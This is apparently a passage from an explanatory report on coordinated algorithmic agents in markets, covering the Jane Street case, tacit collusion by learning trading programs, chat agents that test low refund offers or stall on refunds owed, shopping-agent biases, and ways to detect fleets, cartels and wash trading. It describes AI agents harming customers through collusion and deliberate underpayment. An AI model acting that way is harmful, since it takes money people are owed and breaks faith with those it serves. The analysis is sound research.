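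| Result | Loss of ₹0.6 billion | Profit of ₹7.3 billion |

Jane Street accounted for 15% to 25% of the morning's trading in most of the bank shares. In the first eight minutes, the index rose 1.3%. SEBI argues that Jane Street's purchases held the index up, so other people paid too much for calls and sold puts too cheaply. The afternoon sales then helped to push the index down.

SEBI alleges that Jane Street followed the same pattern on 14 other days, and that on six more it traded heavily near the end of the day to move the closing level. On 10 July 2024, for example, the firm sold ₹28 billion of bank shares and futures in the last hour while holding options equivalent to a ₹442 billion bet on a fall.

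SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the market and ordered them to deposit ₹48.4 billion, their total options profit on the 21 days. Fortune (2025) put this at $570 million, and the firm's trading gains in India over more than two years at $4.3 billion. SEBI hasn't yet investigated most of the other days.

The alleged scheme depended on common control. Foreign investment funds can't buy and resell shares in India on the same day, so an Indian company in the Jane Street group did this trading, consistently at a loss. The group's companies in Singapore and Hong Kong held large positions in futures and options. An Indian company with separate owners would hardly have accepted those losses. According to *Algorithmic Trading and India's SEBI Allegations Against Jane Street* in Today's General Counsel, Jane Street says splitting trades between companies was lawful tax planning.

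The deposit is a poor measure of what other investors lost. SEBI counted all of the firm's profit on Bank Nifty options on 17 January, although banks had already received bad news and some bets on a fall might have made money anyway. It also did not subtract the firm's losses on shares.

SEBI also suggests that the scheme may help explain why 93% of individual traders in futures and options lost money over three financial years. But only 11 of the 21 days fall within those years, and people who trade short-lived options often lose money even when no one manipulates the price.

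### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street told staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage trading", according to an internal email that Reuters saw and Business Recorder reported. If options imply a higher price for the index than the shares do, an arbitrageur can buy the shares, sell the index through options and profit from the difference whichever way the market moves.

On the morning of 17 January, Jane Street bought shares and futures and built an options position that would gain if the index fell. An arbitrage could combine trades in these directions, but its two sides should be about the same size, and the options position was more than seven times as large as the purchases. Most of the options position was therefore a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal, so the legality of the trading depends largely on why the firm bought the shares. In 2024 it told SEBI that it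 made trades of this kind to manage its overall exposure to the market.

The firm also called SEBI's measure of how its trades moved prices "disconnected from actual market dynamics" in a staff memo that Upstox quotes. This criticism has some merit. By SEBI's measure, Jane Street pushed the price of ICICI Bank shares up by ₹1,653 that morning, and everyone else pushed it down by ₹1,659. But a share cost only about ₹990, and its price fell by about ₹6.

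The numbers are large because the measure adds up the tiny price changes between one trade and the next. Suppose buyers pay ₹990.10 and sellers receive ₹990.00. If purchases and sales alternate a thousand times, the buyers' trades add up to a rise of ₹100 and the sellers' to a fall of ₹100, although the price ends where it began. The measure can show that Jane Street was an aggressive buyer, but not how much lower the index would have been without the firm.

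Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* that Jane Street told an appeal tribunal in September 2026 that two earlier reports, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, had found no evidence of manipulation. Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 12 of the 21 days, among them 17 January. SEBI set up a new team in December 2024, which reached the opposite view.

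Jane Street's lawyer argued in October that the index shares had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). That would weaken SEBI's account but not disprove it, because heavy sales can slow a rise without reversing it.

The tribunal hasn't decided whether Jane Street manipulated the market. The appeal concerns whether SEBI must hand over more records, including who was on the other side of the firm's trades. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on the records on 21 October 2026, and that SEBI said its investigation was continuing. The trading ban ended when Jane Street deposited the money, but by early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

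Traders smaller than Jane Street have faced similar accusations. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes a case against two related Indian companies. SEBI alleges that they chose smaller, less frequently traded stocks and used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options.

### Programs that learn to hold back

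Rival trading programs may also earn more by competing less. Suppose two funds know that a share priced at £10 is worth £11. Every 1,200 shares they buy raises the price by 10 pence, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

| | Shares each fund buys | Final price | Each fund's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funds compete | 4,000 | £10.67 | £1,333 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | £10.50 | £1,500 |

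The people who sell to the two funds lose £3,000 when both funds hold back and £2,667 when the funds compete. Holding back also leaves the price further from what the share is worth, which matters to anyone else who relies on that price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a more complicated market of this kind in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their informed traders are programs that learn by trial and error and can't communicate. Other traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, which adds noise to the price. The programs still learned to earn more than they would have under competition, in two ways.

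The first is a threat of retaliation, like the one that pricing programs learned. If one fund in the example bought 4,500 shares while the other held back, the price would rise to about £10.63 instead of £10.50, and the other fund could respond by buying more in later rounds. This is called a *price-trigger strategy*. It works only if there is little noise, because otherwise a fund can't tell whether its rival or someone else moved the price. Prices must also not already reflect most of what informed traders know.

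The second mechanism is a shared learning error, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a cautious trade always earns $1, while an aggressive one is equally likely to gain $8 or lose $4, so it earns $2 on average. A program starts with accurate scores of 1 and 2, and after each trade it updates that trade's score, giving the latest result a weight of 15%. Two losses in a row cut the aggressive trade's score from 2 to 0.34. If the program then stops experimenting, it never tries that trade again, so the score is never corrected.

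If a program overrates a trade, it keeps making it, and the worse results soon correct the estimate. But a program that underrates a trade stops making it and may never discover the mistake. Programs therefore tend to abandon aggressive trades even when they would be profitable. When all of them do this, their profits rise, without any threats or awareness of one another. Noise makes this error more likely, so markets too noisy for retaliation to work aren't necessarily competitive.

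Both mechanisms can work between funds with different owners, whereas a single operator could coordinate the two funds directly. The simulations don't show how often real trading firms hold back this way, and a fund that did might lose the trade to a newcomer with the same information.

### Prediction markets and language models

Prediction markets let people trade contracts on events such as elections. If a "yes" contract costs 46 cents and the matching "no" costs 52, a bot can buy both for 98 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from mismatched prices on one such market, Polymarket, in the year to April 2025.

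The losers are people who sold a contract for less than it was worth, or offered one and didn't update the price in time. Some of them were probably running bots too. Any fast trader can take the profit, as in a latency race, and central control adds little. The bots also bring prices back into line, which helps the next bettor.

Language models could also put small investors at a disadvantage. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market with language models as the traders, and they largely followed the strategies in their instructions. He warns that models given similar instructions may all react alike.

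Investors could lose money because their programs act alike without anyone coordinating them. If a thousand people asked the same assistant about the same bad news, they might all sell within a minute and push down the price they each get. A broker that handled their orders together could match some of them with buyers and spread the rest over the day.

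## What changes when one company's agent deals with millions of customers?

When one agent handles all of a company's customers, the company can find out which offers people accept, while each customer sees only their own conversation. Shoppers have unknowingly taken part in such price tests. In experiments, people with weaker negotiating agents got worse terms. There is little public evidence on whether companies use chat agents to refuse or delay refunds that they owe.

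### Testing an opening offer

Suppose a company sells a blender for $100 and owes a full refund to anyone whose blender arrives broken. Its chat agent first offers a partial refund, but pays the full $100 to everyone who insists. The company tests two opening offers on customers chosen at random. Half of the customers offered $60 accept it, so the average payout is $80. Only 40% of those offered $40 accept it, but the average payout falls to $76.

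About 620 conversations with each offer are enough to show with reasonable confidence that their results differ. A company with 10,000 such disputes a day would have that many conversations in three hours, and could then save $40,000 a day. A customer might have one such dispute a year, and can't see that six in ten of the people who got the $40 offer ended up with $100.

The company can save more by sorting its customers. Suppose half of them have complained before and half haven't.

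| Customers | Accept $60 | Average payout | Accept $40 | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complaint | 75% | $70 | 70% | $58 |
| Complained before | 25% | $90 | 10% | $94 |
| Everyone | 50% | $80 | 40% | $76 |

The cheapest policy is to offer $40 to first-time complainers and $60 to the others, which lowers the average payout to $74. The company owes everyone $100, but first-time complainers get $58 on average and the others get $90.

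Such a test can also mislead the company if it records only payouts. If the lower offer drives away one more customer in fifty, and each would have brought in $200 of future profit, the lost profit cancels the $4 saved per customer. Low offers are therefore safest for companies whose customers can't easily leave.

### Different prices for different people

Sellers can use the same method to set prices. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings on individual pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about people to charge them different prices for the same thing. They studied documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothing shops.

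Some of the tools set prices for a whole group of shops, while others adjust offers to one person's location, browsing or past purchases. A pharmacy, for example, could send a discount only to occasional customers, because regular ones would buy anyway. In its order to the companies, the FTC also asked about tools that use people's return and customer-service history, the kind of information the blender company used.

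Several suppliers said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, but these are sellers' claims about their own products. Many of the examples in the findings are hypothetical. In its press release, the FTC wrote that details such as location and browsing history "can be frequently used" to target prices, but the staff paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented, objecting to the release of findings before the staff had established any definite effect on prices.

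The evidence on price testing is better. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) reports a study in which volunteers filled identical baskets at the same moment on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. Of 437 participants in September 2025, 193 sent in usable screenshots, covering five shops. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals differed by about 7%.

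Some tests seem to have varied how prices were presented. At one shop, everyone saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Instacart's website told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is roughly the gap between a household that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. Instacart said that it assigned prices at random. If so, few households would always get either basket. The researchers found no link between prices and shoppers' age, income, race or gender, so the findings are evidence that Instacart experimented on customers, not that it set prices for each individual.

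Instacart's price-testing programme was meant to show retailers what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart ended all such tests after an investigation, and denied that they had ever used personal data or individual shopping behaviour.

### Refusal and delay

A company can also save money by making it harder for customers to claim what it owes them. Suppose it owes a customer $30, and pursuing the claim takes half an hour, which the customer values at $10. Pursuing the claim is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three. The company may know that everyone who persists gets paid, but a customer who has been refused twice may guess that the chance is one in four and give up.

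Stalling used to cost companies money as well. If each dispute over a $30 refund takes half an hour of an employee's time, at a cost of $12, and 40% of customers give up, the company saves an average of $12 in refunds per dispute but spends the same amount on wages. A chat agent removes most of the wage cost, so stalling becomes profitable. The company can also give the agent no authority to pay more than a fixed amount, so customers can't get more by pleading with it.

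This argument rests on incentives, and direct evidence is missing. Neither the FTC's findings nor the negotiation experiments described below measure refusals or delays. To show that a company was stalling on purpose, an investigator would need its internal records, including those showing how many valid claims it refused and whether it had tested refusals to see who would give up.

### One mistaken rule for everybody

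A chat agent can harm customers even if its operator wants to treat them fairly. Suppose each human employee wrongly refuses one valid claim in 5, while a chat agent wrongly refuses one in 20. A customer refused by an employee can call again and speak to someone else. If the employees' mistakes are independent, only one customer in 25 is wrongly refused twice. The chat agent repeats its mistake however often the customer asks, so one customer in 20 never gets the money.

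In practice, many people don't ring again after being refused. The chat agent would still leave fewer people without a refund than the human staff, unless about 94% of those refused rang again. However, its mistakes are harder to escape and always fall on the same kinds of customer.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study a related problem among competing firms, *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their main model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

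Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. A mistaken ranking puts the best candidate last but keeps the other two in order. Each firm's own reviewer makes this mistake one time in five, and the algorithm makes it one time in twenty. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 7.30 | 7.08 |
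| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.83 | 7.25 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, the average hire is worth 7.25, compared with 7.30 when both use their own reviewers. A firm ends up with the worst candidate only if neither firm's ranking puts the best one first. This happens one time in 25 with separate reviewers and one time in 20 with the shared algorithm.

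Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the firms' own reviewers are, under two conditions.

1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is on average better than the second choice on the same list.
2. A firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The paper compares the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's trip slower. The losses in its examples are modest. In one example with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two firms, the total falls by about 4%.

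Sharing an algorithm can also help. If rankings typically erred by putting the worst candidate first, two firms with the same list would do better than two with separate lists, because only one of them could hire that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe ranking models in which sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can avoid much of the loss if they take their rivals' choices into account instead of all interviewing the same top scorers.

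The best real data come from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants with online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software advised against about 42% of the applications, which usually meant rejection. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If each recommendation had independently had a 42% chance of being negative, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000.

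Part of the difference may arise because someone unsuited to one job is often unsuited to similar ones. But the researchers calculated that every applicant would have received at least one positive recommendation if they had applied for every job. Pymetrics also reused people's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several employers.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. This defence doesn't apply to refunds, because when a chat agent wrongly refuses one customer, the company keeps the money and no other customer gets it. They also argue that a bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many, which does apply to refunds.

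### When both sides send an agent

Customers can now use agents of their own, but the agent's quality matters. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents haggled in four versions of the market, and only the deals made in one of them were carried out. In two of the others, each person was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

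For the same item, sellers whose agent was Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers whose agent was Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Anthropic concludes that those with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is limited, because only 28 people were represented once by each model in the mixed markets. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, so the share of people who prefer Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%. The participants were also colleagues trading with each other, and none faced a company's agent.

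*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to that of a shop and its customers. Language models bargained over real products, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers using the same model got an average discount of 6.1%, while those using the older GPT-3.5 got 3.0%. Buyers with weak agents paid up to about 2% more in total than those with strong ones, and sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less.

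The seller's choice of model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If this holds more widely, a company gains more from using a better agent than its customers gain from using better agents of their own. However, the seller's private knowledge of the wholesale price may explain part of the difference.

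Some buyer agents also told the seller their budget when asked, then accepted prices above the list price because the budget allowed it. DeepSeek's models and the newest GPT models in the study didn't overpay in this way. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also finds that more capable agents secure more of the possible gains and are better at avoiding contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

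### Shopping agents with the same weakness

Sellers can also profit from a shopping agent's biases, such as a tendency to choose products near the top of a list. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the list 77% of the time. People have biases too, but these vary from person to person, while a trick that works on one copy of a shopping agent will probably work on the agent of every customer who uses that model.

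Affonso simulated six sellers, a platform that ranks their products, and a shopping agent that gives each product a score:

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, badges and persuasive descriptions

The bonus for first place is 1.3. Under the formula that turns scores into choices, the agent is 3.7 times as likely to pick a product in first place as the same product in fourth. If position and presentation are equal, it is less than 6% more likely to pick the best of the six products than the worst.

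The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error what paid best, without communicating. Affonso measured customers' gain as the quality of the product they got minus its price.

| Who adapts to the shopping agent | Change in customers' gain |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Customers gained when only the sellers adapted, because the better sellers, who earned more per sale, put more effort into their descriptions, and the platform still ranked products by quality. When the platform learned to sell the top places, sellers of poor products could pay for a higher ranking, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

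The size of the harm depends on the assumption that position matters far more to the agent than quality. Position bias alone caused a 29.4% loss, so an agent that shuffled the list before reading it should avoid much of the loss. Having customers overrule half of the agent's choices reduced the loss from 37.1% to 15.1%. The simulation keeps prices fixed and assumes the agent never improves. It doesn't show that any real platform ranks products this way.

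### Could customers' own agents restore the balance?

Customers also benefit from companies' chat agents. If examining a complaint takes $12 of an employee's time, a company loses money by looking into a $5 claim and may ignore such claims. A program can examine each one for a few cents, at any hour. It can also give the same answer to everyone with the same complaint, however politely or fluently they write. Hedden and Raghavan regard greater consistency as a more certain benefit of algorithms than reduced bias. A company that tests different offers on its customers deliberately gives up some of that consistency.

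None of these studies compares the refunds that chat agents and human staff pay on similar claims, so they can't show whether customers gain or lose overall.

A customer's own agent would probably help most against delay, because it can wait for hours or ask again every day with almost no effort from the customer. In the blender example, an agent that always insisted would get $100 every time, and the company would have no reason to test low offers. The vendor of a popular assistant could learn that insisting works from its users' past disputes, just as the company learns from its customers.

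The company might then charge more. If one blender in a hundred arrives broken, raising the average payout from $74 to $100 adds 26 cents to the cost of each blender sold. All buyers would then share a cost that had fallen on the customers who accepted low offers.

Better agents help less when customers have nowhere else to go. In the bargaining tests of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyer agents did worse under monopoly with every model. Customers would also depend on the assistant's vendor, which might have interests of its own. If the vendor earned a commission from the blender company, for example, it would have less reason to build an agent that always insisted on the full $100.

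## Can an outsider tell that many agents are acting as one?

An outsider can sometimes show that many agents have one controller, but similar behaviour alone is weak evidence. Traces of common ownership, such as money moving between accounts, are stronger evidence. Researchers have screened real auction bids and linked real trading accounts. But they have tested the pricing-program audits described below on simulated sellers, and the method for finding a fleet in traffic is still only a theorem.

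### Similar behaviour and common control

Agents that know the same things often act alike. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, where demand is higher during the week. Every hotel knows what day it is, so they can all raise their rates on weekdays without any agreement. The paper argues that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid prices from moving together.

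Agents with one controller, however, may act differently from one another. The company with a hundred cars sends 28 of them down route A and 72 down route B. BF Corp varied the length of its poker bots' pauses to make them seem human.

A better clue is that an agent gives something up so that another can gain. A fleet car may take a slow road to spare the rest of the fleet a delay, or a seller may pass up a profitable price cut. Such behaviour can have innocent explanations, since some drivers prefer a scenic route and some sellers are careless.

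Some fleets don't leave even this clue. In the simulated commute, a small selfish fleet sends all its cars down A, as separate owners in a hurry would, so no record of the cars' routes could show that they had one operator.

### Finding a fleet in traffic counts

Suppose a city can count the cars on each route but can't tell which ones belong to a fleet. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) examines whether the city can work out how many fleet cars took each route. The paper calls this the *inverse fleet assignment problem*.

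Suppose the city counts 755 cars on route A and 245 on route B of the commuting roads, and knows that 300 of these cars belong to a selfish fleet. Both routes take 16.4 minutes, so the fleet's operator compares only how much one more car on each route would delay the rest of its fleet.

| Fleet cars on A | Fleet cars on B | Delay to the fleet from one more car on A | Delay to the fleet from one more car on B | What the operator would do |
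|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 272 seconds | 103 seconds | Move cars to B |
| 83 | 217 | 150 seconds | 150 seconds | Leave them |
| 60 | 240 | 109 seconds | 165 seconds | Move cars to A |

Only the split of 83 and 217 fits, so the independents must account for the other 672 cars on A and 28 on B.

Jamróz and Kucharski prove that at most one split fits whenever the operator gives its own cars' travel time more weight than the independents'. This covers selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets, but not social or altruistic ones. To see why, let *w*₁ be the weight on the fleet's time and *w*₂ the weight on the independents' time. If a road carries *q* cars and *f* of them belong to the fleet, one more fleet car there raises the total that the operator wants to minimise by

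*w*₁ × *t*(*q*) + *w*₂ × *q* × *t*′(*q*) + (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *f* × *t*′(*q*)

The city can calculate the first two terms from its counts. Only the last term depends on how many cars belong to the fleet. Suppose two different splits fit the same counts on separate roads.

1. Some road X has more fleet cars in the second split than in the first, and some road Y has fewer.
2. In the first split, the operator has cars on Y and gains nothing by moving one to X. An extra car must therefore cost it at least as much on X as on Y.
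3. In the second split, an extra car costs more on X than before and less on Y, because *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂. The operator would gain by moving a car from X to Y, so it wouldn't have chosen this split.

The theorem also covers overlapping routes, provided that when cars change routes, the routes that gain cars become slower relative to those that lose them. In some networks, different ways of dividing cars among the routes put the same number of cars on every stretch of road. The city can then work out how many of the fleet's cars are on each stretch, but not how many take each route.

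If the two weights are equal, the last term disappears, and different splits can produce the same counts. A social fleet of 300 cars brings the commuting roads to the optimum of 597 cars on A and 403 on B, unless the independents alone already exceed the optimum on one road. The fleet adds 97 cars to A if 500 of the 700 independents take it and 197 if only 400 do, so the city counts the same traffic in both cases.

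An altruistic fleet can be just as hard to locate. Suppose the city counts 30, 30 and 40 cars on three routes and knows that 30 of the 100 cars belong to such a fleet. If the independents are all on the first and third routes, the fleet takes the second, where it delays none of them. If they are all on the second and third, it takes the first. The city gets the same counts in both cases. Jamróz and Kucharski consider this less of a problem, because a city has less need to find a fleet that is helping other drivers.

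A city can use the theorem to work out where a fleet's cars are, but not whether there is a fleet. The commuting roads have counts of 755 and 245 both with no fleet and with a selfish fleet of any size up to 338. A city that wrongly believed there was a fleet of 300 cars would still calculate that 83 of them were on A.

The city therefore has to know the fleet's size and objective beforehand. If the fleet serves several pairs of origins and destinations, the city needs to know how many fleet cars serve each pair. It also needs accurate formulas for travel times. If it believed that an empty B took 14 minutes instead of 15, it would put 52 fleet cars on A instead of 83.

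Jamróz and Kucharski prove that small counting errors lead to small errors in the result, although their limit on the error loosens as the two weights get closer. They have not proved the same for errors in the other information the city needs. They give no results from real traffic, do not settle how to handle several fleets at once, and leave identifying individual cars to later work.

### Bids that are too far apart

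Statistical screens search price records for patterns that competing sellers wouldn't produce. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found such a pattern in Japanese auctions where firms bid for contracts and the lowest bid generally wins. Surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning bid.

Suppose a firm bids $100,000 for each of many contracts, and no rival ever bids between $100,000 and $103,000. The firm could have bid $102,000, won just as often and earned $2,000 more on each contract. A firm bidding only for its own profit should have done so. One possible reason for the gap is that the other bidders knew which firm was supposed to win and deliberately bid well above it.

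This screen needs only the bids, and in its extreme form, no private information the bidders might have had can explain the pattern. An earlier paper, *Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018), calls a test "safe" if competitive bidders are certain to pass it. A safe test protects honest firms from false accusations, but a cartel may pass it too.

Other suspicious patterns are easier to explain without collusion. Firms that take turns winning may be colluding, or each may be too busy after winning one contract to bid low for the next. *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were almost equal. In a competitive market, chance largely decides who wins these auctions, so narrow winners and narrow losers should on average have similar costs. If the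 winners still differ systematically from the losers, for example by having gone longer without a contract, costs are a less likely explanation.

Firms can also learn to pass a screen. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms' bids after an intervention and found that the bids no longer failed a test for bid-rigging. They conclude that the firms had kept colluding and were hiding the evidence.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a way to test whether two sellers' pricing programs are coordinating. The test compares the spread of the sellers' prices with the prices that simulated Q-learning programs would charge if each owner had chosen its program's settings for its own benefit. This comparison makes sense only if the sellers use Q-learning programs, and the evidence for it comes from simulations.

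None of these screens can distinguish a cartel from a single owner. A person who secretly controlled three bidding firms could produce the same bids as three separate firms with an agreement.

### Profit left unclaimed

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing whether a seller could have earned more by charging a different price. When both sellers in the earlier simulated market charged $1.92, each earned about $34 a day but could have earned $41 by undercutting the other at $1.66. The $7 difference is the seller's *regret*. When both charge the competitive price of $1.47, neither could earn more by changing its own price, so the regret is zero.

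The audit keeps the rival's prices fixed, so a seller can't justify a high price by saying that a cut would have started a price war. Hartline and colleagues consider prices collusive if they depend on that threat.

A seller may have good reasons to charge different prices on different occasions, so the audit examines each price separately. Suppose there are two sellers, and buyers value each seller's product at anything between $0 and $100. The first seller's product costs $10 to make, and the second seller always charges $66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value neither product above $50, and it charges them $30 and everyone else $66.

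For every 100 buyers, the first seller earns about $1,780. No single price would have earned it more than about $1,773, so comparing its earnings with the best single price reveals no problem. But if it had replaced every $66 price with $60 and kept its $30 prices, it would have earned about $1,911.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the test comparing a seller's prices with the best single price can fail even when nobody has private information. One seller can steer a rival's standard learning program into charging high prices, and both sellers then pass the test.

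For each round of sales, the auditor needs the seller's price, the quantity sold and the probability with which the program chose each price. It doesn't need the program's code or the records of the seller's rivals. However, the auditor has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the program must sometimes try those prices at random.

The 2024 version required a seller to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. The refined version lets a seller avoid some prices, but the auditor then makes the least favorable assumption about sales at those prices. If a seller sold 50 units at $1.50 and never tried $1.60, the auditor assumes the seller could also have sold 50 at $1.60.

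The audit may need a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues give a formula for a number of rounds that is always enough. It gives about 290 million rounds for ten possible prices, each used at least 5% of the time, with a permitted regret of 5% of the highest price and 95% confidence. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, and the researchers' simulation used one million. They consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

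A bigger weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If each product in the two-seller market cost $1.53 to make instead of $1, a seller whose rival charged $1.92 would maximise its own profit by charging $1.92 too. An auditor who can't rule out the higher cost has to let both sellers pass.

This also happened with learning programs in the 2025 paper's simulation. A seller with a cost of 0.10 usually charged 0.60, although the highest competitive price was 0.50. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit only if the auditor knew its true cost.

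Failing the audit doesn't show who controls the prices. The two landlords who charged $1,800 could each have earned $2,000 more a month by charging $1,640, so both would fail whether they had agreed on the rent, used a program that maximised their joint income, or used one that misjudged their tenants.

A seller with a badly designed program could also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because firms use pricing programs to make money and good ones are readily available. The audit also covers only what happened, so a seller who tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program would pass if it ran the competitive one.

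### Following the money between accounts

Ownership records and payments can link accounts directly, even if the accounts behave differently. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of US securities trading that regulators can search. Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes a trader whom the SEC, the US markets regulator, accused of placing orders he meant to cancel, sometimes through accounts at different brokers or in other people's names. SEC staff uncovered the scheme by analysing records in the database.

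The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) has since changed what customer information the database holds. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*, brokers no longer have to report names, addresses or Social Security numbers, but the system of customer identifiers remains. An identifier can connect one customer's accounts at several brokers, but it can't by itself reveal that somebody is using a friend's account.

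On a blockchain, a public record of transactions, outsiders can see payments but not the names behind them. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) describes a search of the Ethereum blockchain for *wash trading*, in which accounts that share an owner or have a secret agreement trade with each other to make a market look busier. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that had passed digital collectibles among themselves, then checked whether one account had supplied the group's money or collected it at the end. With these and other signs, they identified 12,413 cases, including 7,839 in which the accounts had a common funder.

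Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, studied Polymarket, where people could trade through many accounts without proving their identity. Wash traders and honest market makers both repeatedly buy and then sell, so the researchers distinguish them by who they trade with.

Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1 for how consistently it sells its positions instead of waiting for the event's outcome. Its new score is halfway between this starting score and the average score of the wallets it trades with. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

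If a group of wallets always closes its positions and trades only within the group, every wallet in it keeps a score of 1. A market maker also starts at 1, but if all its customers start at 0 and trade only with it, its score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3. The researchers flag a trade only if both wallets score above a cut-off, which they set separately for each market at 0.8 or higher, so they don't flag the market maker's trades.

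The method flagged nearly 25% of Polymarket's trading volume between November 2022 and October 2025, and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. With a single, stricter cut-off of 0.99, it flagged 18% of the volume. Direct payments and shared display names supported some of the links between wallets, including links within clusters of tens of thousands of wallets. But no list of proven wash traders exists, so nobody knows how many of the flags are correct.

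The method can also miss large groups. In one market, 3,866 wallets bought at 99.6 cents and sold at 99.5, almost certainly not to make a profit. They traded with 12 wallets that seem to belong to legitimate market makers, not with each other. The researchers say their method generally doesn't flag such trades.

### Timing and shared equipment

Accounts may also send requests at the same moments, pay with the same card or connect from the same network address. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had coordinated timing, identical traffic patterns and shared payment methods. Technical details of the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers.

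The accounts that Anthropic attributes to another lab, Moonshot AI, were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic also found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. A shared payment card or network address may therefore lead to a reseller instead of whoever decides what the accounts do.

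Anthropic could see all this because the accounts were on its own service. Another customer or a journalist would have had much less evidence.

### How many matches would be wrong?

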